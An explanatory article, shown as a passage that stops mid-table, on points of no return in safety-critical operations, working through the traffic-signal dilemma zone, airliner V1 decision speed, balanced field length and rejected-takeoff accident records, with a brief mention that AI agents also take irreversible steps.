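# Decision speeds, abort modes and points of no return in safety-critical operations, and how to mark them in AI plans

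## What a point of no return is and why it is fixed in advance

A point of no return is the moment in an operation after which returning to a safe earlier state is no longer possible within the accepted risk. The phrase comes from air navigation, where it meant the point on a flight after which the aircraft no longer had enough fuel to return to its departure airfield. Many other operations have one. An airliner accelerating on a runway reaches it when too little runway remains to stop, and a surgeon may reach it with a single cut.

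People who run safety-critical operations usually decide where the point of no return lies before they start. Airline pilots use a speed called V1, which US federal regulations (eCFR) define as both the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop and the lowest from which the takeoff can continue after an engine failure. Crews bound for remote islands use a fuel formula. Spaceflight controllers prepare abort modes, ways of ending a mission early that can each be used only during a stated part of it. The same question applies to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step plans on someone's behalf, because some of their steps cannot be undone.

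### Two separate limits

In practice, a point of no return involves two limits, which depend on different facts about the operation. The everyday phrase suggests a single line with safety on one side.

The latest safe stop is the last moment at which the first stopping action can begin and still succeed. Once that moment has passed, the operation is beyond its point of no return. On a road or runway, that moment depends mostly on speed, brakes and the distance left.

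The earliest safe continuation is the first moment from which the operators can complete the operation safely even if a specified failure occurs. The limit has no meaning unless the failure is specified, because an aircraft may be able to continue with one engine failed but not with two.

These limits can fall in either order. If the earliest safe continuation comes first, there is always at least one safe choice, and between the two limits there are two. If the latest safe stop comes first, a failure between the limits leaves no safe choice. Skill and quick thinking will not help much then. The remedy is to change the operation beforehand, for example with a longer runway, more fuel or a lower speed.

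### The amber light

The clearest worked example is an ordinary traffic signal. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) showed that if the amber is too short, a driver who keeps to the speed limit can be too close to a junction to stop and too far away to get through when the light turns amber.

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The driver reacts in 1 second and then brakes at 3 m/s². With v for speed, δ for response time and a for deceleration, the distance needed to stop is

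vδ + v²/2a = (20 × 1) + 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 87 m.

Now suppose that the amber lasts 4 seconds, and that the width of the junction and the length of the car come to 20 m together. At a steady speed the car covers 80 m during the amber, and the last 20 m of that must take it clear of the junction. With τ for the length of the amber, w for the width and L for the car, the greatest distance from which the driver can get through is

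vτ − (w + L) = (20 × 4) − 20 = 60 m.

The driver can stop if the light changes while the car is more than 87 m away, and can drive through if it changes within 60 m. Between 60 m and 87 m the driver can do neither, and Gazis and colleagues named this stretch the dilemma zone. The car crosses it in about 1.3 seconds, and most drivers do so under a green light without learning that it was there.

Accelerating is a poor solution. A driver who sees the amber at 70 m would have to accelerate at about 2.2 m/s² for three seconds and would leave the junction at nearly 27 m/s, which is illegal if the speed limit is 20 m/s. The car may also be unable to accelerate that hard. A good average car in 1960 could manage only about 0.8 m/s² at 65 mph (29 m/s).

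The person who can remove the problem is the engineer who times the signal. Setting the two distances equal gives the shortest amber that leaves no gap:

τ = δ + v/2a + (w + L)/v = 1 + 3.3 + 1 ≈ 5.3 seconds.

With a 6-second amber the limits overlap, and a driver 87 m to 100 m away can safely stop or drive through. Gazis and colleagues compared their formula with the signals on 15 real approaches. At 13, the amber was shorter than the formula required even under its most lenient assumptions, a 0.75-second response and a very hard stop.

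Most US road agencies still use some form of this equation, according to *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study* (Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2023). Many now split the time into an amber long enough for a driver to stop or reach the line, and a short all-red period for the last car to clear the junction. This changes what counts as a safe continuation. In 39 states a driver may enter on amber and still be in the junction when the light turns red; only West Virginia requires the driver to be clear by then. If the driver only has to enter on amber, the 60 m in the example becomes 80 m and the gap shrinks to about 7 m, even though the brakes and the road are the same.

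*Optimal Driving Under Traffic Signal Uncertainty* (2022), a mathematical study of how a car should approach a signal, assumes an amber light long enough that the car can either stop or enter in time from every position and speed. Without that assumption, there would be positions from which neither was allowed, leaving nothing to optimise. Where both are possible, the car takes the better option.

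Even when the gap is closed, drivers differ in whether they stop. McGee, Moriarty and colleagues (2011), in *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections*, filmed drivers on 83 approaches in five US states. Of the 864 who were about four seconds from the line when the light changed, 56% stopped and 44% went through. Either choice can be reasonable for one car, but it is dangerous when the driver in front stops and the driver behind has decided to go.

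### What response time costs

Response time is the time taken to detect a problem, decide, and take the first action. In the example, the vehicle covers 20 of the 87 metres during this time. Braking takes the other 67 metres, so the driver must press the pedal at least 67 metres before the line to stop safely. A driver who first notices the amber at that point is too late, because the vehicle will travel another 20 metres before braking begins.

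Suppose, for illustration, that the one second consists of 0.3 seconds to see the amber, 0.4 to decide and 0.3 to move the foot. To stop at the line, the driver must then start moving the foot at least 73 m before it and start deciding at least 81 m before it, so the light must change when the car is at least 87 m away. Each stage moves the usable limit further back, while the physical limit stays at 67 m.

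The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a US handbook for road safety staff, gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 seconds for the stages together. It counts four stages because it separates noticing an object from working out what it is. For the car in the example, that range puts the usable limit between 77 m and 117 m. US highway designers generally assume 2.5 seconds, to cover most drivers in most conditions.

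At traffic signals, where people half expect a change, the times are shorter. Gazis and colleagues measured an average of 1.14 seconds. McGee and colleagues found a mean of 1.00 second among 2,422 drivers, but 15% took longer than 1.33 seconds, which adds another 6 or 7 metres at 20 m/s. All of these drivers stopped, so the sample leaves out anyone who hesitated and then drove on, and drivers as a whole may be slower than it suggests.

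The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) describes the neat sequence of stages as a "convenient fiction". A driver who sees a vague shape ahead may start braking before recognising it, and may change the manoeuvre halfway through. Adding up the stages can therefore overstate the time an alert driver needs. The guidelines still describe the simple model as reasonable for design, because the drivers most likely to need the full time allowed are those taken by surprise.

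The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) makes a similar allowance in aviation by requiring V1 to include the speed the aircraft gains while the pilot recognises an engine failure and reacts to it.

### The physical limit and the published mark

Operators cannot see the last point at which stopping is still safe, so they use a published mark in its place. The mark is a speed, time, landmark or call that they can see or hear. It can differ from the true physical limit, sometimes on purpose.

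Roads normally have no such mark for the amber light, but Yan, Radwan and colleagues tested one on a simulated road in *Driver Behavior During Yellow Change Interval* (2005). They put the words "SIGNAL AHEAD" on the road at the computed stopping distance, which was 86.5 m for a 45 mph (20 m/s) limit, almost exactly the figure in the example. A driver should stop if the light changes before they reach the words, and go if it changes after they have passed them.

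Forty-two volunteers each drove through 16 junctions with the marking and 16 without. They ran 26 red lights without it and 9 with it. The share who drove on when stopping was the only safe choice fell from 10.6% to 4.3% with the marking. The share who stopped when they should have gone also fell, from 24.3% to 20.2%, but that difference could be due to chance.

A test on a real road in Florida supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. *Field Testing of a Proposed Pavement Marking*, by Elmitiny, Radwan and colleagues, compared a junction where the words were painted with an unmarked junction on the same road. After a publicity campaign, red-light running was down 46% at the marked junction and 13% at the other. But the marked junction started with nearly five times the other's rate, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Only 32 of 100 people surveyed on the nearby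 campus had noticed the marking.

The painted words are in the right place for only one speed. By the same formula, a car needs 56 m to stop from 35 mph and 124 m from 55 mph. Suppose the amber lasts 4.5 seconds, the figure Yan and colleagues give for a 45 mph road. If the light turns amber just after a driver doing 35 mph passes the words, and the driver continues at a steady speed as advised, the car will reach the line after the light has turned red. A driver doing 55 mph who is 100 m from the line when the light turns amber should stop according to the marking, but would have to brake harder than the formula allows, even though there is time to go through. Yan and colleagues meant their rule only for drivers travelling at about the speed limit.

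Even the "physical" limit depends on a judgement about risk. The 3 m/s² in the example is comfortable braking, close to the average that McGee and colleagues measured. Gazis and colleagues put a very hard stop at half the acceleration of gravity, about 4.9 m/s². At that rate the car stops in 61 m instead of 87 m, including the distance travelled during the driver's reaction, and the dilemma zone almost disappears, but the driver behind may not be able to stop as quickly. The definition of a point of no return includes the words "within the accepted risk" because accepting a different level of risk would put the point somewhere else.

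### Why operators set the mark beforehand

To decide on the spot whether to stop or go, a driver would need to know the car's speed, its distance from the line, its braking ability, the width of the junction and the length of the amber. The signal doesn't show how long the amber will last. *Driver Understanding of Yellow Indication Laws* notes that drivers rely on how long they expect it to last. That expectation may come from a different junction. The engineer who times the signal has days to look up or measure nearly all of these things.

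Deliberating also uses up the distance available for stopping, because the car moves 20 m closer to the junction every second. A driver who sees the amber at 95 m has 8 m to spare, or 0.4 seconds. A driver who spends a full extra second working out the exact answer will decide to stop too late to do so. If the point of no return is marked in advance, the calculation is already done and the driver only has to check whether the car has passed the mark.

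Preparation probably also shortens the rest of the response. According to the National Academies guidelines, a driver's expectations affect how quickly they detect a hazard, recognise it and choose what to do. Someone who has already decided what to do on each side of a mark has less to decide when the hazard appears. A shared mark also deals with the two cars in a row, at least if both drivers know the rule and are travelling at similar speeds.

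The drawback is that the mark depends on a forecast. Whoever sets it must assume a speed, a response time and a rate of braking, any of which may be wrong on the day. The person on the spot may then see that the mark is wrong but have very little time to act. Gazis later co-wrote a paper confirming that an amber timed by the 1960 formula removes the dilemma for a driver approaching at the speed limit. But with the 5.3-second amber from the example, a driver doing 25 m/s instead of 20 still faces the dilemma between 113 m and 129 m from the line.

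## How an airliner's takeoff decision speed is set

If an engine fails during the takeoff run, an airline crew can either stop on the remaining runway or take off on the engines that still work. V1 is the speed beyond which they should continue the takeoff. Crews need a new V1 for each takeoff because it depends on the aircraft's weight and flap setting, the runway, the temperature and the airport's elevation.

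### What V1 means

The eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols* gives V1 a two-part legal definition. V1 is the highest speed at which a pilot can first brake or reduce thrust and still stop within one certified distance. It is also the lowest speed at which a pilot who has lost the critical engine (the one whose failure does the most harm) can continue the takeoff and reach a required height within another certified distance.

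Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed", but the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its pilot guide to takeoff safety that the name is misleading. A pilot who begins to decide at V1 will act later, when the aircraft is going faster and has less runway left. To act at V1, the pilot must notice the problem and decide before then.

The FAA's *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998) describes the long history of confusion over what V1 means. US rules of 1957 called V1 "the critical engine failure speed" and required an allowance for delays, but did not specify whether the allowance belonged before or after V1. People later called V1 the engine failure recognition speed, and then the takeoff decision speed. Failure, recognition and decision are three different moments, and the FAA used a fourth, the pilot's first action, when it certified aircraft.

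In 1990 US accident investigators asked for a clear definition of "takeoff decision speed", and in 1993 the FAA proposed one. Comments on the proposal showed that the industry disagreed about what the speed meant. The present two-part definition, which does not contain the word "decision", replaced the old term in 1998, according to *High Time to Redefine V1* (Lacagnina, 2011).

The old name, "decision speed", is still in use. Lacagnina found it in recent publications by the FAA and by accident investigators in four countries, and blamed the new definition, which at 72 words is too long for everyday use. Lacagnina petitioned the FAA to adopt "takeoff action speed" instead, but the petition had drawn no comments after two years. Airbus' *Control your speed… at take-off* also uses the heading "Decision speed", although it tells crews to be ready to decide before they reach that speed. According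 to AOPA's *Mentor Matters*, an article from a US pilots' association, many pilots still believe they can stop if an engine fails at any speed up to V1, but that belief leaves no time to react.

### The three certified distances

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer measures how much runway it needs and publishes the results in the flight manual. The FAA's guide describes three distances, and the runway must be long enough for the longest of them.

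- **All-engine go distance:** the distance to accelerate, lift off and reach 35 feet (about 11 m) with every engine working, plus 15%.
- **Engine-out accelerate-go distance:** the distance to reach 35 feet when one engine fails at least one second before V1 and the pilot continues.
- **Accelerate-stop distance:** the distance to accelerate, respond to an engine failure or other event at least one second before V1, and brake to a complete stop.

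The manufacturer chooses the speed at which the engine fails in these calculations, but must use the same speed for stopping and for continuing. eCFR's *Takeoff path* requires the failed engine to stay off for the rest of the engine-out takeoff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerate-stop distance* (2012) requires the stopping calculation to include acceleration to the highest speed the aircraft reaches, which may be slightly above V1.

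Because the runway length is fixed, an airline calculates the greatest weight at which the aircraft can meet each of the three requirements on that runway. The lowest of the three weights is the limit for that takeoff. A twin-engined aircraft loses half its thrust when one engine fails, so one of the engine-out cases usually sets the limit. A four-engined aircraft loses only a quarter, so the limit is more often set by the all-engine distance with its extra 15%.

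Airbus explains that V1 must also be high enough for the rudder to keep the aircraft straight after a sudden engine failure. It must be low enough for the brakes to absorb the energy of a full stop, and no higher than the speed at which the pilot raises the nose to lift off.

### The seconds allowed for the crew

Test pilots measuring the stopping distance know they are about to stop, so they typically take a second or less to apply the brakes, close the thrust levers and raise the speedbrakes (wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway). Airline pilots do not know whether or when a failure will happen, so the rules add time both before and after V1.

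The calculation allows at least one second before V1 for the pilot to react to an engine failure, or longer if the test pilots took longer. The aircraft keeps accelerating during that time. If an engine fails half a second before V1, the aircraft will normally have passed V1 by the time the pilot can act, and the pilot should continue the takeoff. The FAA's guide suggests that a crew might agree before takeoff to continue if they are still unsure about an engine failure 5 knots before V1.

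After V1, the calculation adds the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at that speed, to allow for the extra time an ordinary crew may need to complete the three stopping actions. According to the guide, those two seconds are not time for deciding whether to stop. With the allowances, the published stopping distance is typically 400 to 600 feet (120 to 180 m) longer than the distance the test pilots achieved.

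Where the two seconds are added has changed over the years. Before 1978, manufacturers added one second between each of the three actions. For designs submitted after March 1978, they had to assume that the aircraft kept accelerating for two seconds beyond V1 before the pilot acted. This gave a longer and more cautious distance, but it did not match pilots' training, which taught them to have begun stopping by V1.

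The stricter rule also had commercial effects. Manufacturers could keep building older designs under the older rule, and those aircraft could take off from the same runway with more passengers or cargo. Most of the designs under the stricter rule were European, and a major European manufacturer complained of unfair competition. In 1998 the FAA replaced the two seconds of acceleration with two seconds at a constant V1, which shortened the runway needed by about 150 feet (46 m) on average.

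In exchange, manufacturers of new designs had to calculate stopping distances with fully worn brakes and publish figures for wet runways. The FAA estimated that worn brakes would add an average of 150 feet for aircraft with typical steel brakes, and that the wet-runway rules would add 220 feet on wet runways. It concluded that the package was at least as safe as the old rule. Pilots and the Canadian and Dutch authorities generally opposed the package unless it also applied to existing aircraft, but the FAA declined to extend it to them.

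The critics had a point about dry runways, because carbon brakes usually work as well worn as new. An aircraft with them gains the shorter distance on a dry runway with little to offset it. The FAA's argument depends on averaging over all conditions, and it is strongest for wet runways, for which the earlier rule made no specific allowance.

### A calculation on a 2,500-metre runway

A simplified example shows how little room these rules leave when an aircraft is as heavy as the runway permits. Suppose that it accelerates at 2 m/s² with all engines working, that V1 is 75 m/s (146 knots), that the crew take two seconds to change from accelerating to full braking, and that the aircraft then slows at 3 m/s². If the speed stays constant during those two seconds, the distance needed is

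75²/(2 × 2) + (75 × 2) + 75²/(2 × 3) ≈ 1,406 + 150 + 938 = 2,494 m.

The aircraft stops 6 metres before the end of the runway. That margin may not exist, because an aircraft uses some runway turning to line up for takeoff. In 1998 US rules did not explicitly require airlines to subtract that distance.

Now suppose that the crew start to stop three seconds late. The aircraft has reached 81 m/s and used 1,640 m of runway. The two-second transition takes another 162 m, which leaves 698 m for braking. The speed at the end of the runway is

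√(81² − 2 × 3 × 698) ≈ 49 m/s, or about 95 knots.

Most of the harm comes from the first second of delay. A crew who are one second late leave the runway at about 53 knots, and a crew who are two seconds late leave it at about 77. Under steady braking, an aircraft loses little speed per metre while it is moving fast and much more near the end, so even in the successful stop it is still doing 53 knots with 124 metres to go. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 and takes one second to do so needs about 130 metres more to stop, on a runway with 6 metres to spare.

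These figures are consistent with the FAA's description of a heavy jet near V1, which typically gains 3 to 6 knots every second. A crew who complete the transition in less time than the manual allows, or who use reverse thrust, will cross the end of the runway more slowly. Burst tyres, a slippery surface or hesitant braking will make the speed higher. Judging by past accidents, the FAA considers a higher speed more likely.

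### Trading stopping against continuing

Lowering V1 reduces the runway needed to stop after an engine failure, because the crew begin any stop at a lower speed. It also increases the runway needed to continue the takeoff, because the engine may have failed earlier in the run, and the aircraft must then gain more of its speed on reduced thrust. Raising V1 has the opposite effects.

Suppose an engine failure halves the example aircraft's acceleration, so that it gains only 1 m/s each second. It lifts off at 83 m/s and needs another 450 m to climb to 35 feet. For simplicity, the failed engine keeps giving full thrust until V1, so the run up to that speed is the same in both columns.

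| V1 | Distance to stop | Distance to continue to 35 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m/s (136 knots) | 2,182 m | 2,670 m |
| 75 m/s (146 knots) | 2,494 m | 2,488 m |
| 80 m/s (156 knots) | 2,827 m | 2,295 m |

At a V1 of 75 m/s, the two distances are almost equal. Engineers call this a balanced field, and the common distance is the balanced field length. It is generally the shortest runway from which an aircraft of that weight can take off, because any other V1 makes one of the two distances longer. For a given runway length, the balanced V1 generally allows the greatest takeoff weight.

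Depending on the runway's length, the same aircraft can have either the gap or the overlap seen at the traffic signal. On a 2,300 m runway, the crew could stop in time only if they began at or below about 72 m/s, but could safely continue after an engine failure only from about 80 m/s. A failure between those speeds would leave them with no safe choice, as in the dilemma zone. The airline must prevent this before departure, usually by removing passengers or cargo, because the route largely determines how much fuel the aircraft needs.

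On a 2,800 m runway, the crew could continue the takeoff from about 66 m/s and could still stop from nearly 80 m/s, so any V1 in that range would work. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (1994), a package of teaching material for airlines, calls the ends of such a range the minimum and maximum V1. An airline can choose a "reduced V1" within the range to leave more room for stopping.

Most airline takeoffs have some spare runway of this kind, but when the FAA wrote its pilot guide, few airlines told crews how much. Crews usually received only the balanced speed, which in the example is 75 m/s, about 9 knots below the highest speed from which they could stop on 2,800 m. The guide advises crews to treat V1 as the limit however much runway seems to remain. This rules out some stops that would be safe, but a crew at that speed can't reliably judge by eye whether the runway ahead is long enough.

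A small error is also less dangerous when the crew continue than when they stop. According to the guide, if the engine fails one second earlier than the calculation assumes and the crew continue at the limiting weight, the aircraft crosses the end of the runway at a height of 15 to 30 feet instead of 35. If all the engines are working, it crosses at about 150 feet. If the crew of the example aircraft are one second late in stopping, it runs off the runway at 53 knots. These figures support a bias towards continuing near V1, provided that the aircraft can fly and the crew calculated V1 from the right weight and runway.

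### Wet runways and reverse thrust

The certified stopping distance on a dry runway is calculated without reverse thrust, although pilots normally use it. The FAA excluded it to leave a margin for things the calculation omits, such as brakes still hot from the last landing or a runway with less grip than the test runway.

Water reduces braking so much that the FAA treated wet runways separately. In 1993 it proposed assuming half the dry braking force on a wet runway, unless the manufacturer could demonstrate more. In the example, the aircraft would then slow at 1.5 m/s² instead of 3. Without reverse thrust, the highest speed from which the crew could stop within 2,500 m would fall from 75 m/s to about 64 m/s (124 knots). They would still have to reach about 75 m/s before they could continue to 35 feet after an engine failure.

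The wet-runway rules narrow this gap in two ways. They let the manufacturer count reverse thrust, which raises the highest speed from which the aircraft can stop. They also reduce the required height at the end of the runway from 35 feet to 15, which lowers the lowest speed from which the crew can safely continue. If a gap remains, the aircraft must take off at a lower weight.

With the lower V1, an aircraft that continues its takeoff after an engine failure passes about 20 feet lower over trees and buildings. The FAA accepted this because a lower V1 means fewer high-speed stops on a slippery surface. It also noted that British rules had allowed a 15-foot height on wet runways for many years with no reported problems. The new standards did not automatically cover existing aircraft or new ones built to existing designs, so two aircraft on the same wet runway could have V1 speeds calculated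 on different assumptions.

### The rules for rejecting a takeoff

Crews can use V1 to judge whether they can still stop after a failure, but not whether the failure is serious enough to justify stopping. Airlines therefore divide the takeoff run into stages and accept fewer reasons to stop as the speed rises.

At low speed, the crew reject the takeoff for almost anything abnormal. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (Van Es, 2010) found that airlines end this stage at speeds between 70 and 100 knots, most often at 80 or 100. The example aircraft reaches 80 knots after about 420 m and can easily stop from there. One pilot calls out the speed, and the other must answer. According to *Rejected Takeoff*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, the exchange also lets the pilots compare their airspeed readings and confirms that neither is incapacitated.

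From that call up to V1, the pilots stop only for serious problems, typically an engine failure, a fire or something that makes the aircraft unsafe to handle. In theory the aircraft can still stop from these speeds, but the pilots must brake quickly and fully, and anything that weakens the brakes can cause an overrun.

Burst tyres, which may seem an obvious reason to stop, show why the list has to be short. A burst tyre makes stopping harder, because the wheel loses its braking force and hard braking may burst other tyres. If the crew take off instead, they can burn or dump fuel, prepare, and land with the whole runway ahead of them. A crew who reject at high speed may have as little as 40% of it left. According to SKYbrary, Airbus advises pilots to continue after a single tyre failure within 20 knots of V1 if there is no sign of other damage. In 1991, McDonnell Douglas gave similar advice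 for suspected tyre failures.

After V1, the crew continue the takeoff unless the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. Van Es's examples are several engines failing at once and an aircraft too nose-heavy for the pilot to raise the nose. In such cases an overrun may be the least bad outcome. This exception is necessary, but it is the hardest part of the rule to apply, because a pilot has a second or two to tell an aircraft that cannot fly from one that is only shaking and making a loud noise.

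No list of failures covers every situation a crew may face. The FAA's guide describes a crew whose right thrust lever jammed partway while the left one moved normally. The captain tried to reject the takeoff but could not close the right lever. The aircraft was light and accelerating fast, so the captain advanced the left engine, took off, and later landed safely on one engine. The guide's normal rule is that pilots should not change their minds once they have begun to stop, but it presents this case as good judgement in a situation that training had not covered.

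### How crews keep to the mark

According to van Es, most modern aircraft suppress minor warnings during takeoff, from about 80 knots until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet. This makes crews less tempted to stop for a fault that could wait. It also means they should take seriously any warning that does appear.

The pilot who is not flying watches the airspeed and calls "V1". The call takes time, so SKYbrary advises finishing it as the aircraft reaches V1. If the pilot in the example began the call at V1 and took half a second to say it, the aircraft would be about 2 knots above V1 by the end. Some aircraft make the call automatically, so a distracted pilot can't forget it.

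At many airlines, the captain keeps a hand on the thrust levers until the V1 call and then takes it off, even if the first officer is flying. Pilots usually begin a rejected takeoff by closing those levers. Taking the hand away makes the captain less likely to pull the levers back by reflex if there is a startling bang just after V1, and it shows the other pilot that the time for stopping has passed.

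Automatic brakes shorten the response after the decision speed. Once armed, they apply full pressure when the pilot closes all the thrust levers above a set speed, usually 85 to 90 knots. In a simulator study for the training aid, crews who used them stopped with more runway left on average than crews who braked only by foot. The brakes helped in the first few seconds, since most pilots soon overrode the system and pressed the pedals themselves.

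### Who may reject the takeoff

Many airlines allow only the captain to reject a takeoff, even when the first officer is flying. The main argument for this rule, according to *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), an article in the aviation magazine BCA, is that it prevents confusion about who is deciding. Near V1, two pilots acting on different decisions could be worse than both acting on either one.

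The drawback of reserving the decision for the captain is delay. If the first officer is flying and notices the problem, he or she must report it, and the captain must understand the report, decide, and take over the controls. In the example, with one extra second of delay, the aircraft overruns the runway at 53 knots instead of stopping on it. An airline with this policy in effect asks its first officers to detect problems earlier, although the published V1 stays the same.

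Other airlines, including many regional ones, let first officers reject a takeoff they are flying, while the captain can reject any takeoff. A few airlines and most business flight departments, whose pilots are often highly experienced, let either pilot call for a stop and require the pilot flying to carry it out. This avoids waiting for the captain's approval, but it relies on both pilots having the same idea of which problems are serious enough to stop for. SKYbrary describes another variation in which either pilot may call "stop" but only the captain may act on it.

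In the early 1990s, Boeing used simulators to study how pilots decide whether to reject a takeoff. Roberson and Shontz (1992), in *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs*, put 24 Boeing instructor pilots and 24 airline pilots from five companies through eight situations that called for a decision near V1. They varied the order of the situations to keep practice from distorting the comparison. They recorded whether each pilot stopped or continued, how well the aircraft stopped, and whether the pilot completed the procedure.

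The study is weak evidence for any one policy on authority. Half of the participants were the manufacturer's flight instructors, who may have known the procedures better than an ordinary crew. A pilot who faces eight emergencies in a simulator also comes to expect the next one, whereas the FAA estimates that a long-haul pilot will reject a takeoff about once in 30 years. Such an experiment can measure how many metres a change of control adds to the stopping distance, but researchers would need records from airlines with different policies to find out whether captain-only authority prevents bad rejections more often than it delays good ones.

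## What the accident record of rejected takeoffs shows

Nearly all rejected takeoffs end safely, because crews usually stop while the aircraft is still slow. The FAA estimates that crews of Western-built jets rejected about 143,000 takeoffs through the end of 2003, or one in every 3,000. Of these, 97 led to runway overruns that counted as accidents or serious incidents. The 57 accidents killed more than 400 people. The 40 serious incidents would probably have been accidents if the ground beyond the runway had been more hazardous.

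### The risk at high speed

About 0.07% of all rejected takeoffs ended in one of these overruns, but the rate differed greatly between low and high speeds. Training slides in *Takeoff Safety*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, give the speeds at which crews began to stop: 76% at 80 knots or less, 18% between 80 and 100, 4% between 100 and 120, and 2% above 120. Two per cent of the 143,000 rejected takeoffs is 2,860. If all 97 overruns came from that group, about 3.4% of rejections above 120 knots ended in an overrun, which is one in 30, or 50 times the average.

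Both numbers in that division are uncertain. The FAA attributes the overruns "principally" to high-speed rejections, so a few of them may have begun at lower speeds. Nobody keeps complete records of rejected takeoffs. Van Es estimated from pilots' reports that one in 1,800 takeoffs is rejected, which would mean about 239,000 rejections over the same period. If 2% of those began above 120 knots, the risk falls from 3.4% to about 2%, which is still far above the average.

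A stop that begins above V1 must be riskier still, but the records don't show by how much. In 90% of the cases that van Es collected, the aircraft did not stop on the runway. The collection contains only accidents and serious incidents, not uneventful stops, so that figure is not the chance of an overrun. Some aircraft stop with plenty of runway to spare. One that rejected takeoff from above V1 at Gatwick in 2024 had about 700 metres left, according to Masson's *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun*.

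Pilots have almost no chance to learn from experience how to reject a takeoff at high speed. According to FAA figures, a short-haul pilot rejects a takeoff about once every three years. If 2% of rejections begin above 120 knots, that pilot would reject a takeoff above that speed about once every 150 years.

### Two accident counts

Most of what is known about the causes of rejected takeoff accidents comes from two collections of cases. A Boeing-led group of manufacturers, airlines and regulators assembled the first for the FAA's training aid. Van Es, of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, compiled the second from its database to check whether the training aid had worked.

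| | FAA | van Es |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1959–2003 | 1980–2008 |
| Aircraft | Western-built jets | Commercial jets and turboprops of 5.5 tonnes or more |
| Events | 97 overruns | 135 accidents and serious incidents |
| Speed when stopping began | Any | Above V1 only |
| Stops that were the wrong decision | About 52% | 51% up to 1993, 44% afterwards |
| Stops for engine-related reasons | 21% | 23% up to 1993, 18% afterwards |

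The two sets of results are similar but not independent, because a Western-built jet that overran between 1980 and 2003 after its crew began to stop above V1 could be counted in both.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, had reached a similar view before either count appeared. In a letter summarising a special investigation, the NTSB (1990) concluded from cases since the late 1960s that pilots in unusual situations may reject a takeoff at high speed unnecessarily or carry out the stop badly. *Factors Affecting Pilot Decision-Making in Rejected Takeoffs* (1990), a paper on the same investigation, notes that most high-speed rejections end without incident.

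Newer figures do not replace these counts. *A Runway Excursion Excursion* (2024) summarises a 2023 guide from the US business aviation association, which reports that runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the end or side of a runway, made up 41% of corporate aviation accidents from 2017 to 2022. Takeoffs accounted for 21% of those excursions, but that share includes aircraft that went off the side. The guide repeats the training aid's old percentages for the speeds at which crews reject takeoffs. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *Rejected Takeoffs*, a British safety briefing, describes events since 2020 case by case. This is useful for training, but the briefing gives no rate.

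### Late, needless and badly performed stops

A crew can reject a takeoff too late, reject it when the aircraft could have flown, or carry out the stop poorly. These errors need different remedies, and one takeoff can involve all three.

Lateness is the easiest factor to measure. According to the ICAO slides, crews began to stop above V1 in 55% of the 97 overruns and at or below V1 in 25%, and the speed is unknown for the rest. Among the cases with a known speed, about 69% began too late. Some of these crews had decided in time. In van Es's collection, the pilot decided to stop before V1 but acted after it in 17% of the stops up to 1993 and 11% of those afterwards.

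In one accident that the FAA describes, the crew noticed a vibration at 120 knots. When it grew worse, the captain took control and rejected the takeoff just after V1, four to eight seconds after the vibration began. Two tyres had failed. The aircraft reached 158 knots, left the runway at 35 knots and stopped with its nose in a swamp. If the captain had begun to stop at 120 knots, the aircraft would very probably have stayed on the runway.

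Whether a stop was needless is a matter of judgement. The FAA concluded that in about 52% of the overruns, the aircraft could have continued the takeoff and landed at the same airport or another. In one case, the copilot's side window opened at 154 knots, four knots above V1. The crew rejected the takeoff, and the aircraft hit a blast fence, tore open its left wing and caught fire. An open side window is alarming and very noisy, but it does not normally prevent an airliner from flying, so this stop was both late and needless. Other stops must also have been both, because the shares that were late (55%) and needless (52%) add up to more than 100%.

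The FAA attributes about 15% of the overruns to poor stopping. Some pilots braked late, forgot the speedbrakes, or braked fully only near the end of the runway. Many pilots underestimate the speedbrakes. On a typical mid-sized twin-engined jet, raising them at high speed increases the load on the main wheels by 38%. Raising them five seconds late adds more than 300 feet (90 m) to the stop, even with reverse thrust from the working engine. Some pilots also pumped the brakes, a habit from driving that lengthens the stop in an aircraft with anti-skid brakes.

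Most of the overruns happened on runways longer than the aircraft needed at its weight. The earlier example, a 2,500-metre runway with a margin of 6 metres, therefore had less spare runway than the typical accident. The FAA found cases in which pilots thought they had plenty of runway and released the brakes for a time, then reached the far end, where damp rubber left by landing aircraft had made the surface slippery.

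A further 15% of the overruns began with mistakes before departure, such as loading errors. Together with the needless and badly performed stops, these make up the 82% that the FAA considers avoidable. The remaining 18% probably include a DC-10 that overran at Dallas in 1988 after its crew rejected the takeoff very near V1. Eight of its ten brakes failed. They were worn but within accepted limits, and the NTSB's *Brake Performance of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10-30/40* found that they failed at 36% of the design requirement. The manufacturer had tested only new brakes for certification.

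These groups overlap more than the percentages suggest. On a wet runway at LaGuardia in 1989, a Boeing 737 drifted left as the first officer began the takeoff. The crew later heard a bang and a rumble, and the captain took control and rejected the takeoff, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1991). The aircraft ended up in the water and two people died. According to the FAA's account of what appears to be the same accident, the rudder trim was set fully left before takeoff, nobody called out the speeds, the stop began 5 knots above V1, and the crew were slow to change from accelerating to braking. An analyst could reasonably put this accident under preparation, lateness or technique.

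### How long crews take to respond

A simulator study by the airline Qantas in 1970 suggests that many pilots need more than the minimum of one second that the rules allow for reacting to an engine failure. The pilots expected a normal takeoff, but an engine failed just before V1. Van Es reports the delays in two stages:

| Delay | Under 2 seconds | 2–4 seconds | Over 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
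| From the failure to the first call | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| From the first call to the pilot's reaction | 65% | 18% | 17% |

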